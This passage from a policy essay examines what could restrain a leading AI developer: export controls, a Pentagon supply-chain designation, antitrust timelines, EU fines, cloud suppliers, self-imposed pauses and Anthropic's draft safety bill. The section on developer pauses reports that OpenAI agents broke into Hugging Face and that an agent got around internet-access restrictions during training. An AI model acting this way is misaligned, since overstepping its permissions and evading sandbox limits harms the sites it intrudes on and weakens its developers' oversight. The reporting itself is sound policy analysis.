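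The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The interruption lasted 19 days, between a fifth and a third of the time a company usually keeps first place. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter. The conditions may matter more in the long run. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick writes that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on releases of future models.

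An order like this stops sales more effectively than it stops research. Anthropic's American employees could apparently still work with both models, and rivals couldn't distill Fable 5 while it was off the market. A lasting bar on foreign employees could slow research considerably, but less so once AI did most of the research.

The Pentagon also acted quickly against Anthropic. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

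The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates that changed it, even without malicious intent.

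Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably rehear it. The Pentagon took ten days to issue its order, and more than eight months later Anthropic had not got it overturned.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out that the designation keeps Claude out of Defense Department work but not other government work. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Even so, it held a record share sale in November. The ruling could affect other developers, because any company that trains restrictions into its models could face the same argument.

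### Antitrust is much slower

Neither order was about Anthropic's market position. Governments normally use competition law against a company that is too dominant. American law allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product, but forbids it from gaining or keeping one by unfairly excluding competitors. A developer would therefore not break the law merely by automating its research and pulling ahead, but it might if it made cloud companies stop selling rival models.

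Antitrust cases also take years:

| Case | Years to first ruling against the company | Years to remedy or final appeal |
|---|---|---|
| United States against Microsoft, from May 1998 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| United States against Google over search, from October 2020 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| European Union against Google over shopping results, from November 2010 | 6.6 | 13.8 |

If the lead in AI kept changing hands every two to three months, it would do so about 20 to 30 times during a case as long as the American one over Google search. Markets can also change a lot during a case. Netscape had agreed to sell itself before the court first ruled against Microsoft. ChatGPT was released two years into the Google search case, and in 2025 the judge cited competition from AI when he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

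This delay matters less for grade 2, because a developer would probably need years to replace Microsoft's office software across the world, and a court could still intervene in time. But a ruling that took five years would do little to stop a developer that had reached grade 3 in one year.

Regulators have also examined the large firms' partnerships with independent developers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded information from Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI in January 2024. A year later, its staff published a report that described possible harm to competition but required no changes from the companies. Britain's competition authority spent about 15 months reviewing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI before deciding in March 2025 that it did not qualify for a merger investigation. It had already reached the same conclusion about Google's and Amazon's partnerships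 with Anthropic.

In these reviews, regulators examined whether large firms had too much influence over developers. Breaking up the partnerships might have made Anthropic and OpenAI more independent, but it would also have cut them off from money and compute.

The FTC's current inquiry is about consumer protection. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC can sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices, which do not include having a large lead.

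The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, with revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion, or six days of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Losing the European market would hurt much more, but Anthropic could keep selling elsewhere and continue its research.

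### Would suppliers refuse?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft could try to slow Anthropic by refusing to rent it more computers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of a milder risk, that cloud companies could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to compute.

Suppliers would find it difficult to take back computing capacity they have already promised. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon run for seven to ten years, and a supplier that broke one could owe very large damages. SpaceX can cancel its contract on 90 days' notice, but many companies have held first place for no longer than that. Suppliers could more easily refuse new orders, which wouldn't break a contract and would soon affect a fast-growing developer.

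If one supplier refused to sell to Anthropic, it would lose money, and Anthropic could turn to others. Anthropic has already agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, thezvi reports. The large cloud companies would do far more damage if they refused together, but competitors that agree to boycott a company may violate antitrust law.

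TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it could not easily cut off Anthropic without help from its own customers, designers such as Nvidia and Broadcom that supply many AI companies. Chips already in data centres would also keep running. In RAND's simulations, late restrictions on hardware rarely stopped a leader whose AI was improving itself.

Rivals also have some power as customers. Two companies bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and many people believe they are SpaceX and Microsoft, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Based on third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would lose about $3.4 billion in revenue a quarter if both left. But the further ahead Claude was, the more Microsoft would hurt its own products by dropping it.

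### When a developer slows itself down

OpenAI has paused its own work several times. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

In September an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported a few days later that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

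The August pause probably delayed OpenAI by no more than a few weeks, since it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The delay from the September pause is harder to estimate because OpenAI did not set an end date. When Anthropic's prospectus came out in late October, thezvi still considered Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model and expected it to stay ahead at least until OpenAI released version 6.2 of Astra.

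Anthropic therefore seems to have gained at least a few weeks without a strong new competitor from OpenAI. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, before OpenAI announced the wider pause, so that pause can't explain why Anthropic moved ahead. Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, which would have offset part of its gain.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to stop development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

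This change makes some sense. A developer that is six months ahead can pause for three and still be three months ahead, but one that is only two months ahead would end up a month behind, and a less careful rival may take its place. In theory, the policy could therefore restrain a developer that is pulling ahead. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and it can only measure that lead accurately in hindsight.

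Anthropic tells investors that safety work is "resource-intensive" and that it has to divide limited funds between safety, compute and staff, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Anthropic also describes frequent releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier" and warns that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures. These statements imply that safety measures could slow Anthropic relative to its competitors.

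Routine safety work seems to slow Anthropic's progress only slightly. In a sample week in July, the company devoted about 6 percent of its AI research compute to safety. If it had used that compute to improve its models' capabilities instead, and progress had risen in proportion, it would have gained about three weeks of progress over a year. Even this may overstate the loss, since some safety work also makes Claude more useful to customers. A long pause would slow the company much more.

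### A government may want to keep its leader

A government may also protect a leading developer, especially if it fears foreign competition. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as more concerned with American leadership than with regulation. Even the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude more freely, and it kept using a government version after the designation.

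Officials who control releases could also change which developer is ahead by delaying one company's model and approving another's. In June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers".

A leader can also try to influence the rules. In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was privately circulating a draft federal bill, and Anthropic confirmed this. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would have independent evaluators regularly examine large developers and report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

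The judge could do so only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again, according to Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

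An order lasting 45 days would cover at least half the time a company usually keeps first place. But the bill deals only with dangerous models, so a developer could outgrow all its rivals without giving the judge any reason to intervene.

The draft would also bar other federal agencies from halting a model on their own, and it would override some state AI safety laws. Wiblin thinks the White House could still use export controls. If the White House had needed a court order under the draft's standard to stop Fable 5 in June, the evidence Anthropic describes would probably not have been enough.

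Anthropic's spokesperson told AFP that the bill "grants the federal government the ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". Amodei has admitted the company could have handled the proposal better, but described this as a communication problem. Anthropic plans to rewrite the part about state laws. According to Wiblin, the company had so far offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not to let them halt a model.

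Others doubt that safety was the main motive. thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI calls the bill "pretty reasonable" but considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. He also sees a case for limiting emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse, which is a serious argument after Anthropic's experience in 2026.

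The bill wouldn't obviously help Anthropic against the large technology firms, since it would cover them too. The policy framework behind it covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, so most start-ups would be exempt. A leader would benefit mainly because the bill would make it harder for officials to stop any large developer.

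Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could ask the court for an order. If the Commerce Secretary saw the leading developer as a national asset, the judge might never hear the case. Wiblin suggests allowing state attorneys general to ask for an order as well.
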